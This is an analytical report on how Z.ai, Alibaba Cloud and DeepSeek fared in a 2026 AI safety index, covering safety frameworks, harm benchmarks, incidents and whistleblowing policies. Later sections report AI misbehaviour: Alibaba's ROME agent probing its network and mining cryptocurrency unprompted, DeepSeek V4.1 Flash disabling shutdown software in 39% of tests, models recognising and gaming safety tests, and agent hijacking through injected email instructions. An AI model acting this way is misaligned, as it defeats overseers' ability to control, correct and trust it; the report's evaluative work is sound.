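In winter 2025, information sharing made up the largest part of the gap with Anthropic for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and safety frameworks made up the largest part for DeepSeek. Governance's share of the gap ranked in the middle or lower for all three. By summer 2026, Z.ai's governance gap had grown from 1.7 to 3.0. Z.ai's fall from a D to an F added 1.0, and Anthropic's rise from a B- to a B added 0.3. Anthropic had only promised to publish its whistleblowing policy as of the winter 2025 edition, and had published it by the next one.

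## Missing safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by 3 June, the evidence cutoff for the 2026 index. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised one two years earlier. All three lost points for the missing document, but each would keep its overall letter grade if the Future of Life Institute dropped the safety-frameworks domain and averaged the other five.

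### What reviewers look for

The Future of Life Institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, which last updated its own ratings in July 2026.

Risk identification means deciding which dangers to look for. A good framework covers known dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. It also includes open-ended testing, since a new model may be dangerous in ways nobody has listed yet. For each danger, the company should work out step by step how a model could lead to harm, which specialists call threat modelling.

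In risk analysis and evaluation, the company states how much risk it accepts and chooses measurements that show when a model is getting close to that limit. SaferAI wants each risk measurement paired with a safeguard measurement. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a hacking test, the company's filters must block a set share of attempts to misuse it.

Risk treatment covers safeguards, such as protecting the model against theft and monitoring it after release. Risk governance covers who decides on a release, who can object, who audits the process and what the public is told.

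OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which got a C+, shows how these parts fit together. One risk it tracks is that a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing route to such harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a new kind of route.

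Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and may ask experts to probe the model in more depth. It sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must add security controls and protection against misuse, then report how well these work and how much risk remains. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

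OpenAI followed this process for GPT-5. Its advisory group concluded that the reasoning version had reached the High threshold, and outside testers tried to break the safeguards. The framework still has clear weaknesses. Most of its thresholds are descriptions rather than test scores, and reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the advisory group.

### Zhipu AI's promise at Seoul

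In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 organisations listed as making this commitment in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

According to the law firm Freshfields, each company that signed the pledge agreed to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and the steps it would take to stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

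When that summit took place in Paris in February 2025, Zhipu AI had not published a framework. A few days earlier, the UK government had added more companies to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that they included 01.AI, a Chinese developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published a safety framework. By December 2025 it listed twelve, including ten of the original 16 signatories. None of the twelve was Chinese. Six signatories had not yet published a framework: the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax, along with Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

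In the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also recorded how far companies had implemented their safety frameworks. All five Western companies in that edition had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but it was unclear how much of their frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

In the survey for the 2026 index, Z.ai selected "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" as the status of its framework. The institute offered every company the same wording, so the "yet" does not show whether Z.ai was working on one.

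By then, Z.ai was about 16 months past the deadline, which Mistral had also missed. The grading sheet for safety frameworks mentions the Seoul pledge only for Mistral and lists Z.ai under a later Chinese pledge. A reviewer who relied on this sheet alone would not have learned that Z.ai had broken a promise that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never made. The Seoul commitments are one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so Z.ai's record on them counts in that domain too.

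Z.ai does seem to have some of the pieces of a framework. It told the institute that it has:

- a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a tested ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- formal risk management for models that its own staff use widely, with less stringent requirements than for a public release
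- a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold

The last answer is puzzling because the survey defines this threshold as the level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Z.ai may have internal rules that it has not published, or it may have answered loosely, and the institute had no way to check.

A threshold that a company keeps private is also of limited use to outsiders. A published framework could have specified in advance which test result would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights and what Z.ai had to do before releasing them. Outsiders could then have checked whether Z.ai followed it.

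### The Chinese commitments

The Chinese pledge on the grading sheet is the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published them through an industry alliance it runs. Seventeen companies signed at first, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). They included Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

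Some observers saw the Chinese pledge as a counterpart to the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that both commit companies to red-team their models for severe threats, be transparent about what the models can do, and set up an organisation responsible for safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) was more sceptical and called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and much of the pledge concerns data and computer security.

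CAICT presented a revised version with seven clauses in July 2025, which is the version the reviewers saw. The last column of the table shows where the Future of Life Institute placed each clause on its grading sheet.

| Clause | What a company promises | Part of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| I | Name a leader for safety, set up teams to assess risks, define "realistic" risk baselines, take precautions when releasing open models | Analysis, treatment, governance |
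| II | Test models before release, especially their reasoning and their use in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Identification |
| III | Protect training data and business data | Treatment |
| IV | Monitor computer systems, test them for weaknesses, plan for incidents | Identification, treatment, governance |
| V | Disclose safety measures and the abilities, limits and risks of models | Governance |
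| VI | Assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk settings | Identification |
| VII | Take part in international cooperation and improve public understanding of AI | Governance |

Clause I of the Chinese pledge comes closest to setting a threshold, but its "realistic" baseline falls well short of the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to say what level of risk is intolerable, be able to tell whether a model has reached it, and stop if they cannot bring the risk down. The Chinese pledge has no rule for stopping and lets each company define its baseline however it likes. The grading sheet lists only "Not Applicable" for the three Chinese companies under measurable thresholds and under independent advice, audits and oversight.

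Clause II covers testing but does not mention weapons or hacking, so a company could honour it by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal advice.

Clause VI, which most clearly addresses frontier risk, changed between the two versions. In 2024, companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination. In the 2025 version, they promise to assess deliberate abuse instead. The change brought the pledge closer to the misuse risks in Western frameworks but removed the explicit reference to systems that people might fail to control.

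Signing the Seoul commitments helped the companies' grades a little, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". "Generic" is fair, since all the signatories agreed to the same text, which doesn't describe what any one of them does. "Used only as a reference" echoes a note from the institute's staff, who had written under most of the clauses that the commitments were "just for reference". The note probably discouraged reviewers from giving much credit. The staff put the same note under Mistral's Seoul pledge, so they were not singling out the Chinese companies.

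A pledge would deserve more weight if companies showed how they were keeping it. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly showed how they were keeping the first version of the pledge, but the grading sheet for this domain includes nothing from their disclosures. The sheet summarises a voluntary Chinese standard for managing AI risks but gives no evidence on whether the three companies follow it.

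### Why DeepSeek got an F and the others a D-

The grading scale defines an F as "No credible framework" and a D as a weak framework with vague safeguards. On a strict reading, all three companies should have received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided one because reviewers credited them with dedicated safety teams.

There is little evidence for this. Z.ai reported a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that catch harmful content. This work is useful, but it does not involve deciding which dangerous abilities would stop a release.

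The safety team entry for Alibaba Cloud reads "Not applicable", as it does for DeepSeek. Elsewhere in the index, the institute praises Alibaba Cloud for having two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in Alibaba's security team. Reviewers must have drawn on that evidence or on their own knowledge.

DeepSeek may well have people doing similar work. Its head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at a conference in September 2025. But the company did not answer the survey, and reviewers gave it no credit for a team. The difference between its F and Z.ai's D- could therefore come from disclosure as much as from practice.

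Z.ai scored below 1.0 in this domain and DeepSeek cannot have scored below 0, so the domain accounts for less than 0.17 points of the 0.41-point gap between their overall scores.

### What a framework would add

Publishing a weak framework would hardly raise the Chinese developers' grades. xAI has a framework and got a D, one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got without one. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and set score thresholds on some tests. But it did not say who decides whether to release a model, or which safeguards follow when a model crosses a threshold.

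Meta got a C-. It names the executives who approve a release and uses test results to classify some hacking risks, but it gives no thresholds for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's B- is the best grade in the domain. Reviewers praised its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling, and the company commits to having outsiders review about once a year whether it has followed its procedures.

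The table below shows the overall score each Chinese company would have if its framework matched one of these and nothing else changed. The calculation uses the numerical values of the letter grades.

| Framework as good as | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published score) | 0.88, D- | 0.87, D- | 0.47, F |
| xAI's (D) | 0.93, D- | 0.92, D- | 0.64, F |
| Meta's (C-) | 1.05, D | 1.04, D | 0.75, D- |
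| Anthropic's (B-) | 1.21, D | 1.20, D | 0.92, D- |
| One that earns an A | 1.43, D+ | 1.42, D+ | 1.14, D |

A safety framework of Meta's standard would lift Z.ai from a D- to a D. To overtake Meta overall, Z.ai would need roughly a B+ for its framework, which no company has. The figures for DeepSeek may be a little too high because they count its F as 0.

Removing the domain altogether would not change any of the three companies' grades. Averaged over the remaining five domains, Z.ai would score between 0.86 and 0.92 and Alibaba Cloud between 0.84 and 0.90, so both would still have a D-. DeepSeek would score between 0.42 and 0.57, still an F. The missing framework is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these grades.

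This calculation leaves out risk assessment, where a framework would probably also help because it commits a company to running tests. Z.ai's overall score would rise to about 1.26, a D, if it matched Meta in both domains, and to about 1.60, a D+, if it matched Anthropic. These estimates are generous because they count Z.ai's F in risk assessment as 0.

The 2026 grades seem to support such a link. All five companies with a framework passed risk assessment, and the four without one failed. But the five may also have more staff for this work or face more legal pressure. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the institute notes that Western companies were updating theirs as US and EU deadlines approached.

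Z.ai's history is evidence against a strong link between publishing a safety framework and testing for risks. The company has never published a framework, yet it got a D+ for risk assessment in December 2024 and again in winter 2025, the same grade that Meta has now. xAI has a framework but got only a D- for its tests, in which one reviewer found "gaping holes".

Writing a credible framework would also be harder for Z.ai and DeepSeek than copying a Western one, because they release their models' weights. Many of the usual safeguards, such as filters and account bans, work only while the developer runs the model. Meta's framework requires safeguards for open releases to hold up against attackers who retrain the model. If no safeguard can meet such a standard for a dangerous ability, a company can keep the Seoul commitments only by withholding the weights.

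## How the models scored on harm benchmarks

Chinese models came first on two of the four safety benchmarks in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max led HELM Safety, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 led AIR-Bench. These benchmarks belong to the current harms domain, where both companies got their best grade, but that was only a C-. DeepSeek got a D- in the same domain.

The table gives the average scores that the Future of Life Institute showed its reviewers. A perfect score on the first three benchmarks is 1. On the last, the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, a lower score is better.

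| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Company's grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
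| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | – | – | – | D- |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

The grades only loosely match the benchmark scores. Grok 4.3 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on two benchmarks and about as well on the other two, but xAI received a failing grade in this domain after Grok produced sexualised images of children. Meta's Muse Spark has no scores, so Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's lead over Meta in the domain must be based on other evidence.

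### What the benchmarks test

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

- HarmBench checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when the user tries a jailbreak.
- SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence.
- AnthropicRedTeam uses attempts by people to provoke a model into a harmful answer.
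- XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, so a model loses points for refusing too much as well as too little.
- BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, score the replies to the first four benchmarks. For BBQ, the tested model's answer has to match the correct one exactly.

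AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it refuses. People checked that every request breaks a rule, so the benchmark has no harmless requests that would reveal a model that refuses everything.

TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, using more than 30 datasets. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.62, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and Qwen second. Only Mistral scored clearly lower.

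The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six tests of how models behave under attack or when given incentives to misbehave, how often they refuse dangerous virology questions, and how well they recognize their own limits. The three Chinese models scored much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored worse than two of the Chinese models.

### Refusing harmful requests

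The averages on HELM Safety hide very different results on the five tests:

| Test | Qwen 3.6 Max | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
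| BBQ | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.98** | **0.81** | **0.80** | **0.96** | **0.97** | **0.87** |

Qwen did well on all five benchmarks. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much, especially as two of the tests, *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests*, no longer separate strong models. Stanford AIMS lists both as saturated in its benchmark catalogue.

GLM-5.1's low average comes mostly from XSTest. Either the model refuses some safe requests and also answers some harmful ones, or something went wrong in the testing, such as replies that came back empty or garbled. It scored around the middle on XSTest and very high on AIR-Bench, as a model that refused nearly everything would. But such a model should also do almost perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, where every request is harmful, and GLM-5.1 had the lowest score of all eight models there.

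DeepSeek V4 Pro has a real weakness to jailbreaks. Its 0.68 on HarmBench means that they work on it more often than on any other model in the index except Mistral's. Its 0.49 on BBQ is harder to believe, because the older DeepSeek R1 scored 0.97 on the same test in the winter 2025 grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Gemini's BBQ score fell from 0.96 to 0.00, which is worse than random guessing. Gemini is a strong model and the test requires an exact match, so it most likely wrote its answers in an unexpected format. Some of DeepSeek's answers may have been marked wrong for the same reason.

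Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if its zero on BBQ is left out. Leaving out BBQ for DeepSeek too would raise its average from 0.80 to almost 0.89, slightly above Gemini's. DeepSeek's average has fallen since winter 2025, when R1 averaged 0.87, but without BBQ it would have risen from 0.84. Reviewers who compared only the averages that include BBQ would have concluded that DeepSeek's models had become less safe, even though their score on HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, rose from 0.47 to 0.68.

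AIR-Bench also has an error, since Gemini's average of 0.77 is lower than its score in any of the four risk groups. The Chinese models' figures look consistent. GLM-5.1 led or tied for the lead in all four groups. Its biggest advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 was in system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity. GLM-5.1 refused 94% of these requests, compared with 75% for Opus. DeepSeek was weakest in the same group, at 70%.

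The winter 2025 grading sheet had no HELM Safety scores for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Reviewers had scores for both companies in the next edition, and both companies' grades for current harms rose. The new scores probably helped at least Alibaba Cloud, whose benchmark performance reviewers called "stronger than expected".

### Agents, virology and confidence

On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, the Chinese models' weaknesses are concentrated in the first three of the six tests:

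| Test | What a high score means | GLM-5.1 | Qwen 3.6 Max | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Attackers often make the agent break its rules | 75.8 | – | 90.9 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model answers hazardous expert questions | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The model's confidence is far from its accuracy | 58.5 | 66.3 | 57.1 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 50.3 |
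| MASK | The model lies under pressure | 15.8 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Machiavelli | The model deceives others in text games | 56.6 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| TextQuests | The model does needless harm in adventure games | 22.0 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| **Average** | | **54.5** | **56.3** | **60.2** | **34.8** | **42.3** | **57.7** |

The virology score must be the share of questions that the model did not refuse. The grading sheet describes it as the refusal rate, but that can't be right, because the dashboard counts lower scores as better.

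GLM-5.1's average is 19.7 points worse than Claude Opus 4.7's. Three tests account for practically all of that gap: virology (9.4 points), Agent Red Teaming (5.2) and confidence (5.1). The same three tests make up nearly nine tenths of DeepSeek's gap. GLM-5.1 and Opus are level on the three tests of lying, deception and needless harm, though GLM-5.1 lied slightly less under pressure.

A model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests and still fail these three tests, because they require other abilities. To refuse a request on AIR-Bench, the model has to recognise that the request is harmful, which is usually obvious.

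An agent also has to notice when an instruction comes from a stranger and not from its user. For example, a user might ask it to sort through their email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward some private files. The instruction doesn't look harmful, because forwarding files is an ordinary task. CAISI calls such attacks agent hijacking. Agent Red Teaming includes them, along with attempts to make an agent reveal confidential information or ignore its original instructions.

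The virology questions are hard to refuse for another reason. They ask for troubleshooting help that a vaccine researcher might need, and experts selected them because the answers could also help someone do great harm. A developer that blocks them will turn away some legitimate scientists. Anthropic was evidently more willing to do that than Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the developers didn't divide into Chinese and Western groups on this test. Google apparently made the same choice as the Chinese companies, since Gemini answered 99.5% of the questions, exactly as many as Qwen. xAI's Grok 4.3 answered 43.9%, which made it almost as strict as Opus.

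Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and it is unrelated to refusal. A model whose stated confidence is 90% on a set of questions but which gets only 30% of them right is off by 60 points. Humanity's Last Exam measures this on 2,500 very difficult academic questions. All three Chinese models did worse than all four American models that have a score, so there is a regional gap on this benchmark. Poor calibration could harm users who trust a model's stated confidence and follow bad advice. That is very different from helping an attacker, but the dashboard gives both the same weight.

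#### Qwen's missing score

Qwen has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its average covers five tests instead of six. This makes its average look better, because most models did badly on the missing test. Lower scores are better, so Qwen's 56.3 looks better than DeepSeek's 60.2, but DeepSeek averages 54.1 on the five tests that both took. GLM-5.1 averages 50.3 on those five.

If all six tests were counted, Qwen would need to score below about 80 on Agent Red Teaming to stay ahead of DeepSeek, which is quite possible. To overtake GLM-5.1, it would need about 45, roughly what Claude Opus 4.7 got. That seems unlikely, because no other model outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored below 68.

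### Why good scores earned only a C-

OpenAI's benchmark results were among the strongest, but it got only a C for current harms, one step above Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers regarded passing the benchmarks as meeting "basic functionality" and gave a lot of weight to what had happened in practice. The other five indicators cover fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, incidents and military use. The three companies had an advantage on watermarks because Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content. The entries on military use include US allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

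#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If customers fine-tune a model on the developer's platform, the developer can keep its safety filters running, which it can't do once customers have the weights.

Z.ai and DeepSeek released their weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive retraining. GLM-5.1's score of 0.94 on AIR-Bench therefore describes the model as Z.ai released it and is weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model.

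Alibaba was still keeping its strongest model's weights private and had released only those of smaller Qwen models, also without such safeguards. OpenAI and Google do much the same with gpt-oss and Gemma. Open weights may therefore have lowered Z.ai's grade, but they are a weaker explanation for Alibaba Cloud's.

#### Privacy

All nine companies in the index train their models on ordinary users' conversations by default. Anthropic used to ask for permission first but stopped in August 2025. Because the companies share this default, it can't explain why the Chinese companies got lower grades than Anthropic, but other differences in their data policies could. Alibaba doesn't let users opt out of training on their de-identified content. OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt business customers from the default.

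Open weights count in a company's favour on privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run GLM-5 or DeepSeek V4 on its own machines and send nothing to the developer. They also hurt Z.ai and DeepSeek on fine-tuning, so each reviewer had to decide which mattered more.

#### Incidents

In DeepSeek's most serious incident, it left a database open on the internet without a password. The security firm Wiz found more than a million records in it, including users' chats in plain text and keys to DeepSeek's services. DeepSeek listed no security contact, so Wiz sent mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour of Wiz's first attempts to contact the company, but never replied.

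The grading sheet also lists a cyberattack on DeepSeek and dates it to January 2026, but the Reuters story it cites is from January 2025. The attack is weak evidence of harm from DeepSeek's models, since DeepSeek was the victim. The database leak is also from early 2025, so both incidents are older than the winter 2025 edition, in which DeepSeek got a D+ for current harms. They may still have contributed to the later D-, because the indicator for incidents was new in 2026.

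Z.ai's entry concerns its chatbot app Qingyan, which China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named for collecting more information than its users had agreed to. Because a Chinese authority made this finding against a Chinese company, it is hard to attribute to foreign bias.

Alibaba's incident is the most relevant of the three to worries about losing control of AI. During a routine training run, an experimental agent called ROME probed Alibaba's internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the research team noticed it. Alibaba's researchers then described the episode in a published paper. Reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it" and praised its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", so the incident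 may have helped Alibaba's grade as much as it hurt it.

The same entry in the grading sheet lists emergency preparations that match Z.ai's survey answers. Alibaba Cloud never returned the survey, so the institute seems to have put Z.ai's answers in the wrong row. Reviewers who didn't notice the error would have given Alibaba Cloud credit for Z.ai's preparations.

None of these incidents involves a death. Reviewers linked OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's C grades to lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, and nothing comparable appears for the Chinese companies. The Chinese companies' chatbots may have caused less harm of this kind, or such cases may be less likely to reach a court or a newspaper that the institute's staff read.

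### How the US government's tests compare

CAISI's tests provide a check on these scores, because none of the index's four benchmarks uses them. The tests and the scores agree quite well for Z.ai. In CAISI's hacking and biology tests, GLM-5.2 combined strong refusals with weak protection in less obvious cases, as GLM-5.1 did on the index's benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than its predecessor's dashboard score might suggest. CAISI found that publicly known attacks never succeeded against it. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, including DeepSeek V4, but not as long as the closed American ones. This order is consistent with Agent Red Teaming, where GLM-5.1 ranks between DeepSeek and the leading American models.

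The scores aren't fully comparable. CAISI tested the American models as their developers offer them to the public, with any extra filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without such filters, as a company hosting its own copy might do. Users of Z.ai's own service might see more refusals, but anyone who strips the safeguards out of the weights would see far fewer. CAISI therefore treats its results as the minimum a determined user could get out of the model.

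DeepSeek's results were much worse. In September 2025, CAISI tested three of its older models against four American ones. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. The gap in the jailbreak results is too wide to be explained by the openly political tone of CAISI's announcement, in which the US commerce secretary proclaimed that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek R1's score of 0.47 on HarmBench is consistent with CAISI's findings.

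It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek has improved since then, because CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. There is even less evidence for Alibaba. CAISI included a Qwen model in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but only to compare how closely models follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so these government tests have no result to compare with Qwen's first place on HELM Safety.

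A Just Security article that argues for action against Chinese AI developers calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". That description fit DeepSeek in 2025, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests or its resistance to known hijacking attacks. CAISI called GLM-5.2's results mixed. The criticism is stronger for hacking tasks that an agent carries out step by step. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting such tasks either.

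### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a research lab found Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. High scores on refusal tests therefore deserve some caution, whichever country the model comes from.

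Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had the same problem when it tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model often seemed to realise it was being evaluated. It did better than earlier V4 models in several of the 34 evaluations, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

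Fangcun also tested whether the model lets people switch it off, which the four benchmarks in the index don't measure. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

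## Whistleblowing policies under Chinese employment and secrecy law

Z.ai and DeepSeek scored zero on all 29 of the Future of Life Institute's criteria for whistleblowing policies. Chinese law explains very little of this, because a Chinese company could lawfully meet at least 26 of the criteria in full and the other three in part. The law is a much bigger obstacle for an employee who wants to take concerns to a newspaper or a foreign safety institute.

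### The three whistleblowing indicators

One indicator measures whether outsiders can read a company's whistleblowing policy. The lowest tier is for companies that publish nothing, the next for those that publish fragments, and the highest for those that publish the full policy. The best companies also report how many complaints they received and what they did about them.

Another indicator rates the policy's quality. The institute took most of the 29 criteria from the EU's whistleblowing directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and an international standard, and added some of its own on AI. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, and a company gets 0 where the institute has no information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI insiders who want to flag risks, supported the research.

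| Group | Criteria | Examples | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | Anonymous reports, a separate route for complaints about executives | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Protection | 7 | A list of banned reprisals, exceptions to non-disclosure agreements | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Investigation | 5 | Confirming receipt within seven days, a right of appeal | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Quality checks | 5 | Staff training, outside audits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
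| AI safety | 4 | Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **29** | | **5.7** | **5.4** | **0.5** |

The remaining indicator, the company's track record, covers known cases of retaliation, agreements that stop former staff from speaking, and leaders' statements about internal critics. The institute advises reviewers to give evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older evidence.

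In June 2026, only two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a full public whistleblowing policy. The seven companies without one were three Chinese companies, three American ones and Mistral. OpenAI published its policy only after the press had revealed how restrictive its non-disparagement clauses were, as the Future of Life Institute noted in summer 2025. American developers now also face legal pressure, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report.

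A company can score well on quality without publishing its policy. Google DeepMind got 5.6, more than OpenAI, because it described its internal rules in the institute's survey. Meta rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between winter 2025 and summer 2026, when it answered the survey for the first time in two editions. xAI got 1.0. Mistral's published 0.5 looks like an error, since its individual scores work out to 0.1.

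### What the institute found on Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, no reported whistleblowers or retaliation, no disputes over non-disclosure agreements and no leaks. DeepSeek did not return the survey.

Z.ai did return the survey, but answered only one of the 16 questions on whistleblowing, which asks whether the company has a policy covering staff who work on frontier AI. In summer and winter 2025, it chose "Prefer not to answer", which skips the rest of the section. In 2026 it chose "No changes since last year", which also skips the rest. Google DeepMind gave the same answer in 2026, but reviewers could look up the detailed answers it had given in winter 2025, when Z.ai had declined to answer.

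The survey also let companies say that they had no policy, or that they had one and kept it private. Z.ai chose neither, so its silence doesn't prove that its staff have nowhere to go. But it left reviewers without answers to some basic questions:

- whether investigators need management's approval to start work
- whether staff can report a loss-of-control risk that breaks no specific rule
- whether the company's contracts stop former employees from talking about safety

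Even unflattering answers would have helped. In winter 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered only violations of the law and set no deadlines for investigations. It still got more points than Z.ai.

Alibaba's half a point comes from the group's Code of Ethics, which directs employees to report violations of the law, the code or company policy to a compliance officer and promises them protection from retaliation. The code refers to separate whistleblowing rules that are not public. The institute gave the code 7 out of 10 for the range of misconduct it covers, but no more than 2 on any other criterion. The copy it cites is from Alibaba's 2014 filings with the US securities regulator, long before the company had a frontier model.

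#### The Alibaba case

Alibaba is also the only one of the three with a known case of retaliation. In August 2021 an employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in a post that spread across Alibaba's intranet and then Chinese social media. She had complained internally and, by her account, been ignored. Alibaba fired the manager, and its chief executive called the incident "shameful".

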